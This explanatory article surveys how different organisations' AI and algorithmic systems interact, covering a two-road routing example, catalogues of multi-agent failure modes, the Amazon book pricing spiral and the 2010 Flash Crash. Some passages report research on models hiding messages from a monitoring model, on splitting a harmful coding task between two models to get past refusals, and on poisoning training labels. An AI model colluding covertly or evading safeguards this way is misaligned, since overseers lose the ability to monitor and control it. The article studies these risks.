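# When Several Organisations' AI Systems Affect One Another: Failure Modes, Cases and Governance

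## How one organisation's system affects another's

Companies and public bodies are leaving more decisions to machine learning systems, which are programs that derive their rules from data. Shops use them to set prices, employers to sort job applications, and navigation companies to choose routes. Each organisation tunes its system for its own purposes, but what one system does can change the results another gets. A multiparty setting is a situation in which different organisations' systems affect one another's results.

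One organisation's system can affect another's without using machine learning. A few lines of code that copy a competitor's price and add a margin are enough. AI agents are at the more complex end of the range. They are programs that usually run on a language model and take actions over many steps for their owner, such as booking a trip or repairing software. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test today's AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact. Such tests can miss faults that appear only when another organisation's system is present.

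Conflicts between agents are easier to fix when one company runs them all for a single goal. A retailer's thousand warehouse robots can block one another's way, but the retailer sees all of their data, pays for every delay and can reprogram the whole fleet overnight. When the systems belong to different organisations, nobody is in that position. Each owner controls one system, knows little about the others, and may lose by making a change that would help the group as a whole.

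### Four channels of influence

One organisation's system can reach another's through a common market, a shared resource, a common supplier or model, or direct contact between agents.

Systems in the same market can affect one another without exchanging messages. For example, one shop's program lowers the price of a kettle, sales of the same kettle drop at another shop, and that shop's program reacts to the drop. Systems also affect one another when they share a resource with limited capacity, such as a road, power grid or web server, because whatever capacity one system uses is unavailable to the others at that moment.

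Organisations that have no dealings with each other can still depend on the same supplier. If two hospitals buy the same scheduling program, an error in it will disrupt both at the same time. Software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues note, so developers can spread the huge cost of training an advanced model over millions of copies. This is a strong commercial reason to expect that many organisations will end up running the same few models.

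Direct contact between language-model agents is the newest channel. One company's purchasing agent may negotiate with another company's sales agent, or two agents may edit the same document while following different instructions. Several channels can also operate at once. For example, two airlines that license the same pricing software share both a supplier and a market.

### The basic concepts

A system's goal is what its owner wants, and its metric is the measurable stand-in that it optimises. A school, for example, wants educated children and counts exam marks. Goodhart's law holds that a metric stops tracking the goal once somebody optimises it hard. If the school's funding depends on marks, teachers drill pupils for the exam, and marks can rise while learning does not. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends this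 idea from one optimiser to several and sorts the resulting failures into five modes. Another party can break the link between metric and goal even if the owner changes nothing. A shop may count clicks on its adverts because clicks have usually come from buyers, but the count stops tracking buyers once another firm's software starts clicking too.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party whose action causes it, such as smoke from a neighbour's bonfire. Navigation apps impose externalities on people who are not driving. In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) analysed 90 news articles about incidents that navigation technology had caused, and found congestion, damage, pollution and accidents in local neighbourhoods. News articles can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often.

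A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. At a concert where everyone is standing, a person who sits down can't see, so people stay standing even though they could all see just as well if everyone sat. An equilibrium can also be good, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by choosing one option whatever the other does, but if both choose it, both end up worse off than if neither had. For example, two shops on a quiet street may each gain by opening on Sundays, whether or not the other does. If both open, each sells about as much per week as before but pays for an extra day of staff.

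In a feedback loop, one system's output becomes another's input and eventually returns to the first. For example, if the two controls of an electric blanket are swapped, the cold sleeper turns up the heat on the hot sleeper's side, the hot sleeper responds by turning down the cold sleeper's side, and each correction makes the next one larger. Loops can also run through people and institutions. Manheim gives the example of a program that predicts more crime in certain areas. Police send more officers there, the officers record more crime, and those records become the program's new training data.

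### A worked example with two roads

The following example is invented. It adapts a two-road puzzle that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920.

Every morning, many drivers travel from one suburb to one town. Road A is wide but indirect, and always takes 60 minutes. Road B is direct but narrow, and takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if all do. Every driver follows the route given by a navigation app.

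Write x for the share of all drivers on road B. The average trip then takes

60x · x + 60 · (1 − x) = 60 · (1 − x + x²) minutes.

The average travel time is smallest when x is one half. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes and the other half need 60, so the average is 45. A single navigation company that served every driver and wanted to minimise their total time would choose this split.

Now let k companies of equal size share the drivers. Each serves 1/k of them and minimises the total time of its own customers. Write b for the share of all drivers that one particular company sends to road B. Its customers' total time, measured per driver on the road, is

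60x · b + 60 · (1/k − b).

Consider what happens when the company moves one more customer from A to B. That customer spends 60x minutes on B. The extra car also slows down the company's other customers on B, by 60b minutes when added up over all of them. Against this, the customer saves 60 minutes on A. The company keeps moving customers until costs and savings balance:

60x + 60b = 60, and therefore b = 1 − x.

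The same equation holds for every company, so all of them choose the same b. Their k shares must add up to x, which gives x = k(1 − x), and hence

x = k/(k + 1).

Putting this share back into the formula for the average gives 60 · (1 − k/(k + 1)²) minutes.

| Number of companies | Share of drivers on road B | Time on road B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 30 min | 45 min |
| 2 | 2/3 | 40 min | 46.7 min |
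| 3 | 3/4 | 45 min | 48.75 min |
| 10 | 10/11 | 54.5 min | 55.0 min |
| Very many, or drivers choosing alone | nearly all | nearly 60 min | nearly 60 min |

Every company in the table optimised correctly, with no bugs or bad data. Goodhart's law does not apply either, because the metric (the customers' total time) is the goal itself. A better optimiser at each company would produce the same numbers.

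The loss comes from an externality. An extra car on B delays everyone on B, but each of the k companies counts only the delay to its own customers, which is one k-th of the total. A single company would count all of the delay, while each of ten companies ignores nine tenths of the delay it causes. Wan (2015), in *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games*, describes the same mechanism for two parallel roads that both slow down with traffic. Bigger players tend to use the slower road more, because they bear more of the delay from crowding the faster one. Wan also proves that when one such player splits into independent parts, total travel time rises or stays the same.

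One company can't fix this on its own. Suppose one of two companies sends only half of its customers to B, as the best overall plan requires, while the other still sends two thirds. Road B then takes 35 minutes. The first company's customers average 47.5 minutes and the second's average 43.3. Customers of both companies would average 45 minutes if both companies sent half to B, and 46.7 if both sent two thirds. Each company therefore serves its own customers better by sending two thirds, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

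The derivation gives the point at which no company wants to change its plan, but the companies may never reach it. Suppose four companies start with everyone on road B, and each plans the next day's routes on the assumption that its rivals will repeat what they did today. On the second day, every company moves half of its customers to A. On the third, road B looks so empty that all four send everybody back. The traffic then alternates between the two patterns indefinitely, in a feedback loop that no company designed. The average travel time over this cycle is 52.5 minutes, compared with 50.4 if the companies had reached the stable point.

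Economists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows* (2015) defines as the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the cost of the best possible routing. In this example, when drivers choose their routes independently, the ratio is 60/45, or 4/3.

More companies do not always mean worse traffic. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) gives examples of networks in which a few large players do worse than a crowd of individual drivers, although it proves that this cannot happen when the players are identical. The effect of competition also depends on how congestion builds up. *Atomic Splittable Flow Over Time Games* (Adamik and Sering, 2020) models cars that queue at bottlenecks and navigation firms that can see the current queues. Each firm wants as many of its cars as possible to arrive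 before a deadline. On parallel roads in this model, as many cars arrive in time under competition as under the best central plan.

### What research on real navigation apps has found

Studies of real navigation apps suggest that they save users time, but that the apps' environmental benefit can shrink or reverse in heavy traffic once most drivers follow them. A recent field experiment found that steering a small number of trips away from bottlenecks speeds up traffic more widely. None of this research isolates the effect of the number of competing companies, which the two-road example varies.

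Google's own staff estimated that users of Google Maps save 6.5% of their travel time on average. Their paper, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), simulated traffic in Salt Lake City using data from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual.

The most detailed evidence on what happens when nearly everybody uses an app also comes from a simulation. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using real route recommendations from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. The share of drivers who follow the app rises from zero to 100% in steps of ten points, while the remaining drivers take roughly the fastest route, with some random error. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions per vehicle fall at first as more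 drivers follow the app, but the later results differ by city. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom's services still cut emissions by 19 to 22% at full adoption, while in Rome four of the six services eventually push emissions above the level without any app, by as much as 9.1% for Bing Maps. TomTom's "eco" routes, which take fuel consumption into account, produce much the same pattern of emissions as the others.

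Giving drivers a choice of several competing services did not help in these simulations. The results were similar, which is unsurprising given that the services' routes overlapped by 76% on average. Cornacchia and colleagues also ran a simpler version on a square grid of streets. With a single stream of traffic, emissions kept falling as more drivers followed the app. The benefit levelled off only when they added a second stream that crossed the first.

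The companies do not publish their algorithms, so Cornacchia and colleagues had to assume that each recommendation serves the individual driver. Google engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026) confirm this, at least in outline, in *The power of collaboration*, a post on Google's research site. They write that system-wide optimisation is "not yet present" in the top navigation products. Real apps would then belong near the bottom row of the table above, with the drivers who choose alone, and even a very large company would not be using the advantage of its size.

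According to the same post, Google Maps alternated daily between its normal routing and a modified version for six months in ten large American cities. The modified version steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city and changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips. Median speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% on all the segments that the change affected. This is Google's account of its own product, but the alternating days make it a real experiment, and the direction of the result fits the theory. People who used a rival's app, or none, also benefited. However, the diverted drivers received alternatives with similar travel times, so the experiment does not test the harder case from the two-road example, in which a company would have to send some of its own customers down the slow road to get other companies' customers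 home sooner.

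## The catalogues of failure modes

The navigation companies in the two-road example all optimise correctly, but their customers still spend longer on the road than they need to. Several researchers have tried to list the ways systems that work well alone go wrong together. Manheim's list, whose journal version appeared in 2019, is the most mathematical. Hammond and colleagues published a much broader one in 2025, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) concentrates on risks to society as a whole. The three lists differ on what counts as a failure, including whether high prices count when sellers have made no agreement.

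### Manheim's definition

Manheim builds on earlier work with Scott Garrabrant on single optimisers, which described four ways a metric can diverge from its goal. The metric may contain noise, so that the highest scores depend heavily on luck. The optimiser's model may leave out something that matters only at extreme values. The system may behave differently beyond the range the optimiser has observed. Or the optimiser may mistake a correlation for a cause, like a hospital that discharges patients early because healthy patients tend to leave early.

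Other parties can cause any of these failures. Manheim defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as one in which an agent that could do well in some circumstances harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. "Agent" here covers anything that optimises, including fishing fleets and academics. The other agents may be malicious or well-meaning, and the wider system need not break down. An online shop that stocks bad products because it trusted fake reviews has failed in this sense, since its own sales suffer.

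### Why Manheim thinks such failures are unavoidable

Manheim uses poker to show how much harder a problem becomes when it involves other optimisers. In Texas hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five that everyone can see. Even without betting, two players can face about 2.8 trillion different deals. For a two-player version with limited betting, Manheim cites a count of about 10¹⁸, several hundred thousand times as many.

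The game is also difficult because a bet gives away something about the bettor's private cards. The bettor knows this and may bluff, so a good player has to work out what the bet reveals, whether it is a bluff, and how the opponent will read the reply. When Manheim wrote, researchers had essentially solved one two-player version with fixed bet sizes. A program had also beaten top professionals at the two-player game without fixed bet sizes, but nobody had come close to solving it.

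Unlike poker, most real settings have no fixed rules or known deck, and any model of one has to leave most of it out. Machine learning can still work because most relationships can be approximated without checking every case, but the approximation is least reliable far from the training data, and hard optimisation tends to push a system there. Manheim also relies on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He infers that control will be imperfect if the system is more complex than the model. Other optimisers widen this gap because they model the AI system, which would then need to model their models of it.

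This argument establishes that errors will happen, but not how often or how serious they will be. A thermostat has no model of the weather and still keeps a room comfortable. People can also simplify the world instead of making their models bigger, as traffic lights do by sparing drivers from guessing one another's intentions. Manheim himself described the failures seen by 2019 as "minimally disruptive", though he expected worse from more sophisticated systems.

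### Failures without an opponent

Two of Manheim's five failure modes can occur without ill will. In the first, accidental steering, several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and together they cause a failure that none would have caused alone.

Manheim gives two toy models of it. In "group overoptimization", each agent can raise the metric by less than some critical amount a, but together they can push it past a. The printed formula is circular because it uses the metric's value to choose the metric's definition. The intended relationship is that the goal rises with the metric up to a, then falls as the metric rises further.

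The threshold model is cleaner. Each agent i controls one number, xᵢ, which is also its metric. The goal is the same for everyone and depends on the sum of all the numbers:

G = a + Σxᵢ if the sum is at most T, and G = a − Σxᵢ if it is larger.

Suppose there are five agents, the limit T is 100, and the starting level a is 0. If every agent sets its number to 20, the sum and the goal are both 100. If every agent raises its number to 21, each metric improves by 5%, but the sum rises to 105 and the goal drops to −105.

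A single agent can cause the failure by moving to 21 while the other four stay at 20, which makes the sum 101 and drops the goal to −101 for all five. Capping each agent at 20 doesn't make the group safe either, because a sixth agent at 20 brings the total to 120. Each agent can see only its own number, which still looks as good as before.

Manheim's example is fishing in several regions. Each fleet watches the fish in its own waters, but the population spans all the regions, collapses once the combined catch is too large, and recovers very slowly. He also applies this model to the two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

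Coordination failure, the other mode without an opponent, occurs when agents clash even though their goals are potentially compatible. In the toy model, agents bid for a fixed resource and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. Money they spend on bidding is no longer available for using what they win. Bidding only moves the resource from one agent to another, whereas using it well could benefit everybody.

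Manheim doesn't calculate how much the agents waste. Economists have a standard model that does, the Tullock contest, for bidders who care only about their own share. Suppose the whole resource is worth V. A bidder who spends c, while all the others together spend S, ends up with

V · c/(c + S) − c.

It pays to bid more as long as an extra pound of bidding brings in more than a pound's worth of the resource. The bidder therefore stops where

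V · S/(c + S)² = 1.

With n identical bidders, S is (n − 1)c, and the equation gives c = V(n − 1)/n². All bidders together spend V(n − 1)/n. In other words, they burn a fraction (n − 1)/n of the resource's value on deciding who gets it. For a resource worth £1 million:

| Bidders | Each spends | All spend together | Each is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | £250,000 | £500,000 | £250,000 |
| 5 | £160,000 | £800,000 | £40,000 |
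| 10 | £90,000 | £900,000 | £10,000 |

If both bidders halved their bids, each would still get half the resource and be left with £375,000. If only one halved its bid, that bidder would be left with only about £208,000.

Manheim's own version is odder, because his agents' goals depend on what all of them produce with the resource. He maintains that even agents with the same goal will overspend if they don't coordinate. That seems to require that they don't know they share a goal, since an agent that knew would gain nothing by outbidding an equally capable partner. His example, research funding, doesn't need this assumption because scientists prefer different projects. Every project may do some good, but time spent competing for grants is lost to research, and sometimes the loss outweighs the benefit.

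### Failures with an opponent

In the remaining modes, a victim faces an opponent with different goals. These modes differ mainly in whether the opponent can affect the situations the victim encounters, the data it learns from, or the machine it runs on.

Adversarial optimisation exploits gaps in the victim's model. In the toy model, the victim wants a large value of x but sees only a noisy reading of it, X, and the noise varies with another quantity, y. The opponent wants x to be small and knows which values of y make the noise greatest. For example, a company might buy used batteries and pay most for those with the best test results. A seller who knows which test stations are erratic can keep sending weak batteries to those stations and sell the ones that happen to score well.

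Manheim's real-world example is momentum ignition, a tactic used in financial markets. A trader buys or sells to start a price movement, other participants mistake it for a genuine signal and join in, and the trader profits from the price change the others cause.

In a stranger variant, the opponent relies entirely on the victim's choices. The victim's metric is its goal plus a random quantity X, and the opponent's metric is its own goal multiplied by X. If X averages zero, the opponent's metric is useless by itself, because a negative X turns good results into bad scores. But the victim keeps picking situations in which its own metric is high, and X is positive in most of them. Among the situations the victim picks, the opponent's metric therefore tracks the opponent's goal.

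In the toy model of input spoofing and filtering, a victim learns from public data which actions work best, and an opponent fabricates or hides some of that data. Fake product reviews are the obvious example. A seller can also discourage reviews from customers who are likely to be unhappy, which makes the average misleading even if every review is genuine. In finance, spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, which is illegal. Momentum ignition with real trades belongs under adversarial optimisation instead, because the price does move and the victim misreads why.

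In goal co-option, which requires the deepest access, the opponent controls a computer that the victim runs on or relies on, and can change the victim's reward function, outputs or data. Manheim cites experiments by Xiao, Xiao and Eckert in which changing a limited number of labels in the training data severely damaged a classifier's performance. He notes that where security is poor, breaking in may take much less effort than fooling the victim from outside.

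### Manheim's proposed remedies

Manheim reviews the main approaches to AI safety and finds that many do little for systems that interact. One such approach is to limit how hard a system optimises. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the available options instead of always taking the best one. This can keep a system from exploiting others or over-optimising by accident, but it won't protect the system from an exploiter or prevent failures that come from the interaction itself. In the threshold model, for example, five restrained agents are safe only if their choices happen to add up to 100 or less.

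Isolating a system would prevent harmful interaction for as long as it stayed isolated, but it would also prevent useful interaction. Formal safety guarantees work where people understand the setting extremely well, as in Manheim's example of a safe-driving model, which can rely on the known physics of keeping cars apart. Human supervision is already too slow for many systems, and people are not especially good at avoiding exploitation themselves. Manheim is more hopeful about Paul Christiano's proposal to build capable systems out of many coordinated ones, although the early versions only made predictions and did not act.

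Manheim concludes that designers can reduce these failures but not eliminate them. A full solution would have to address what Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call embedded agency, the difficulty of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner. Manheim also doubts that safer designs can help much once unsafe systems are in use, unless those systems are recalled, and expects constant pressure to put performance ahead of safety.

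Most of these remedies change one system at a time. That helps the battery buyer, who can learn to distrust erratic stations, but it does little for the bidders in the contest, who need a common rule, such as a cap on bids or a fixed split. Manheim points to economic research on such rules when he describes coordination failure, and warns that agents can exploit the rules too. But he barely mentions such rules among his remedies, apart from a brief suggestion to redesign financial markets.

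### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the systems' incentives, asking how far their goals agree and whether cooperation between them is desirable. In miscoordination, systems with the same or nearly the same goals fail to cooperate. In conflict, systems fail to cooperate although their different goals leave room for mutual gain. In collusion, systems cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in a market.

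Conflict here has the unusually wide meaning of any outcome that could be better for one party without being worse for another. So the two navigation companies in the two-road example are in conflict even though neither has done anything hostile, because a different split between the roads would get both groups of customers to town sooner.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with an experiment of their own. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as drivers do in America, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. Paired together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in two. Each trained copy followed its own rule, and both rules were meant to let the ambulance through. The experiment shows how good training in two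 places can produce a joint failure, but it doesn't show how common such clashes are, because the experimenters chose the conflicting rules.

For conflict, they cite a test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. For collusion, they cite Motwani and colleagues, who asked one model to hide a message for another in harmless-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18%. Because the researchers told the models to hide the message, the test measures whether models can do this, not whether they would do so without being told. Both experiments used models that are now old.

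Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may instead get worse, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

Their seven risk factors are mechanisms that can lead to any of the three failures. Two of them concern what the parties know and can promise. Information asymmetries arise when one party knows something the other doesn't. For example, the honest owner of a good used car may be unable to sell it because buyers can't tell it from a bad one. Problems of commitment and trust arise when parties can't bind themselves to a deal. But binding commitments also carry dangers. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead.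 A deterrent of that kind works best when it is hard to stop, so it would also be hard to stop if it made a mistake.

Selection pressures and destabilising dynamics act over time. Training and the choices of developers and users determine which systems survive and spread, and competition may favour deceptive or aggressive ones. Systems that keep adapting to one another can also cycle through the same behaviours, become unpredictable or amplify one another's behaviour in a feedback loop, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market.

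Network effects come from the way systems are connected. To show how errors build up, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% at first to less than 60% after eight rewrites. The category also includes correlated failures, which become more likely if many agents run on the same few models.

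Multi-agent security covers attacks that need several agents or exploit the links between them. Jones and colleagues, for instance, split the job of writing vulnerable code between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one without working safeguards. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

Emergent agency, the most speculative factor, occurs when a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has, as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. It is the only factor without a case study, and Hammond and colleagues know of no example among advanced AI agents.

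The factors overlap, and one case can involve several. Private information may start a conflict, feedback may escalate it, and a lack of trust may keep the parties from ending it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) still cites the seven factors in its account of risks between agents.

### Patterns of systemic risk

Darius and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin look only at harm that could affect a large part of society. They identify 17 such risks in seven groups, some of which correspond to stages in a system's life. Early on, a mistake can spread before anyone corrects it. In their welfare scenario, one agency's program marks a claimant as high-risk and other agencies' programs adopt the label. Later, a system can settle into a stable but harmful pattern, such as everyone copying everyone else. Help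 Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes another pattern from the study, in which agents learn from one another's outputs and the quality of the information declines. Finally, participants who no longer trust a system may leave, and it may collapse without them.

The other groups cover poor communication, harmful coalitions, the management of shared resources, and simple risks that combine into complex ones. Laboratory evidence supports some of the patterns. Ashery and colleagues had copies of a language model play a naming game, and once a minority with its own convention reached a critical size, the whole population adopted that convention. The two main scenarios in Darius and colleagues' study, a smart electricity grid and a welfare state run partly by AI agents, are imagined. The welfare scenario extrapolates from real scandals over automated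 decisions in the Netherlands and Australia, which did not involve networks of AI agents. Darius and colleagues leave prevention to later work.

| | Manheim | Hammond and colleagues | Darius and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for sorting | How other parties separate a system's metric from its goal | Whether goals agree and whether cooperation is desirable | Pattern of interaction, partly by stage in a system's life |
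| Size of the list | 5 modes | 3 failure modes and 7 risk factors | 17 risks in 7 groups |
| Whose loss counts | The failing agent's own | The agents', and in collusion also outsiders' | A large part of society's |
| Collusion | A passing remark | One of the three failure modes | One of the coalition risks |
| The same error in many systems | No clear place | Under network effects | Partly, as herding |
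| Attacks | 3 of the 5 modes | Mostly under multi-agent security | Mentioned within other risks |
| Main support | Toy models and short examples | 13 case studies, both real and experimental | Literature review and two imagined scenarios |
| Claim to coverage | "Conceptually complete", with three limits | Risk factors not necessarily exhaustive | Not comprehensive |

### Is Manheim's list complete?

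Manheim calls his list "conceptually complete" but names three limits. Its examples mostly involve two parties, or several harmless ones, so it leaves out indirect manipulation and agents that coordinate to manipulate a system. It doesn't cover other factors that make metric failures worse, such as the feedback loop in crime prediction. It also excludes failures that don't come directly from over-optimising a metric, such as bias a system picks up from its training data.

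Collusion shows that the gap is wider than that. Suppose two shops' pricing programs each learn that undercutting the other is unprofitable, and the price of a kettle settles a third above the competitive level. Both owners wanted higher profits and got them. Neither shop has harmed its own outcome, so by Manheim's definition nothing has failed, although every customer is paying too much. His exception for agents that coordinate would cover a deliberate cartel, but these programs have made no agreement. Treating the customer as the victim doesn't help either, because Manheim traces all five modes to models that don't fully account for what others do, and a customer who understands the kettle market perfectly still has to pay the higher price. He mentions collusion only to note that his failure modes can undermine it.

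Manheim's account also fits losses between well-informed parties badly. The two navigation companies know exactly how the roads and the rival behave, and the metric they optimise is their actual goal. The bidders in the Tullock contest understand one another accurately. "Coordination failure" is a reasonable name for both cases, but Manheim's explanation, an incomplete model of the other party, doesn't apply to either. Hammond and colleagues make a related criticism, that over-optimisation helps to explain some risk factors but can't neatly capture all of them.

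Correlated failures are also hard to place among Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes. If twenty employers use the same screening program and it wrongly rejects the same applicant at all twenty, the employers may never notice a loss, because they can hire someone else. No agent has failed by Manheim's definition. Hammond and colleagues can explain the mechanism as a network effect, but the employers didn't fail to cooperate or collude with one another.

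Manheim's claim is easier to defend if it means only that the list covers the ways others can make an optimiser hurt itself. Even then, he gives no argument that there are exactly five, and he does not separate them clearly. For example, he introduces overfishing, his example of accidental steering, as a "type of coordination failure".

Newer catalogues make more modest claims. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisational boundaries, offers a selection weighted by current evidence rather than a complete list. Other researchers have built catalogues from records of failures. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on AI agents inside companies, describes one such catalogue, MAST, whose creators found fourteen failure modes in annotated logs from seven multi-agent frameworks. This method bases the list on observed behaviour, but it can miss failures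 that don't appear in those logs.

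## Pricing and trading programs that reacted to each other

Feedback loops like the ones in the catalogues have occurred in real markets. Two of the best documented took place on Amazon in 2011 and on the American financial markets in 2010. In both cases the programs followed fixed rules that people had chosen, without machine learning, and most of the rules made sense for the owner who used them.

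### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Eisen recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). Both prices were higher the next day.

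Eisen kept checking and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to undercut bordeebook slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract an order. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a margin.

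Write B for bordeebook's price at the start of a round. Profnath moves to 0.9983B, and bordeebook then moves to

1.270589 × 0.9983B = 1.268429B.

Each round therefore raises the price by about 27%, and after n rounds it is B × 1.268429ⁿ. For any two multipliers, prices grow without limit if their product is above one and shrink towards zero if it is below one. Because profnath undercut by only 0.17%, almost any markup by bordeebook would have made prices rise.

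The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, 10.78 times the first day's $2,198,177.95. An increase of that size takes ten rounds of repricing, which fits the ten days from 8 to 18 April. Eisen watched the prices between those dates, according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011).

Eisen did not see the spiral begin, but its length can be estimated. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. Climbing from those prices to the peak would take about 51 rounds, or seven weeks at one round a day. Starting bordeebook at $35.54 instead would add only five or six rounds, because the growth is exponential.

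Neither program had what Eisen calls a "sanity check" on its prices, though either seller could have added one without the other's help. If profnath had refused to charge more than $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $254. This makes the book an easier case than the two-road example, in which a company that held back alone would have served its own customers worse. The damage was small because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

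### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The second loop occurred in American financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

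The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. Worries about Greek debt had made investors nervous, and by 2:30 p.m. waiting E-mini buy orders had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints the regulators' summary and a passage in which the New York Times named the company as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital supplied the selling program, but the fund company chose the settings. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In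 an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell at great speed, probably bought many of the first contracts, but these firms rarely hold much for long. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade over four days and found 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. Together, the 16 never held more than roughly 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund was selling. Once they had bought about 3,300, they began to sell too.

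| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
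| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes while prices are rising fast |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is close to its level before the drop |

The fund's program was set to sell nine per cent of trading volume, and the high-frequency traders added to that volume by passing the same contracts back and forth. In the fourteen seconds before the pause, they traded 27,000 contracts but absorbed only 200. The program's rule required about 2,400 new sales in response to this trading, twelve times the number the traders had absorbed.

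As in the book case, the loop has a threshold. Suppose, as a simplification, that each contract the program sells leads to m contracts being traded within the minute. For each contract it sells in one minute, the program then sells 0.09m in the next, so its sales grow if m is above about 11. In reality m varied, and other investors' trades also added to the volume.

The exchange's safeguard was designed to pause trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise push the price outside a set range. During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. This was long enough for some sellers to withdraw and more buyers to appear.

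There was a separate crisis in individual shares on 6 May. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or unusual risk. This precaution is sensible for one firm, but many systems stopped at about the same moment, and buyers vanished while sell orders kept arriving. The exchange's pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, but these pauses mostly removed the firms that other investors needed to trade with.

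Some sell orders could then be matched only with stub quotes, placeholder prices that firms post to satisfy a rule and don't expect to trade at. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

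### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff said that the fund's sale triggered the fall and that the sale's interaction with other programs made the fall so steep. CME, which runs the exchange, objected. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the sale legitimate hedging and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were just 1.3% of the day's volume. But volume counts every time a contract changes hands, so a large sale can be a small share of it. Measured by the net change in one trader's position, the sale was the largest of the year so far.

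The timing supports the fund more strongly. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. and sold the other 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, while prices were recovering. Heavy selling alone therefore can't explain the crash, and the supply of buyers mattered at least as much.

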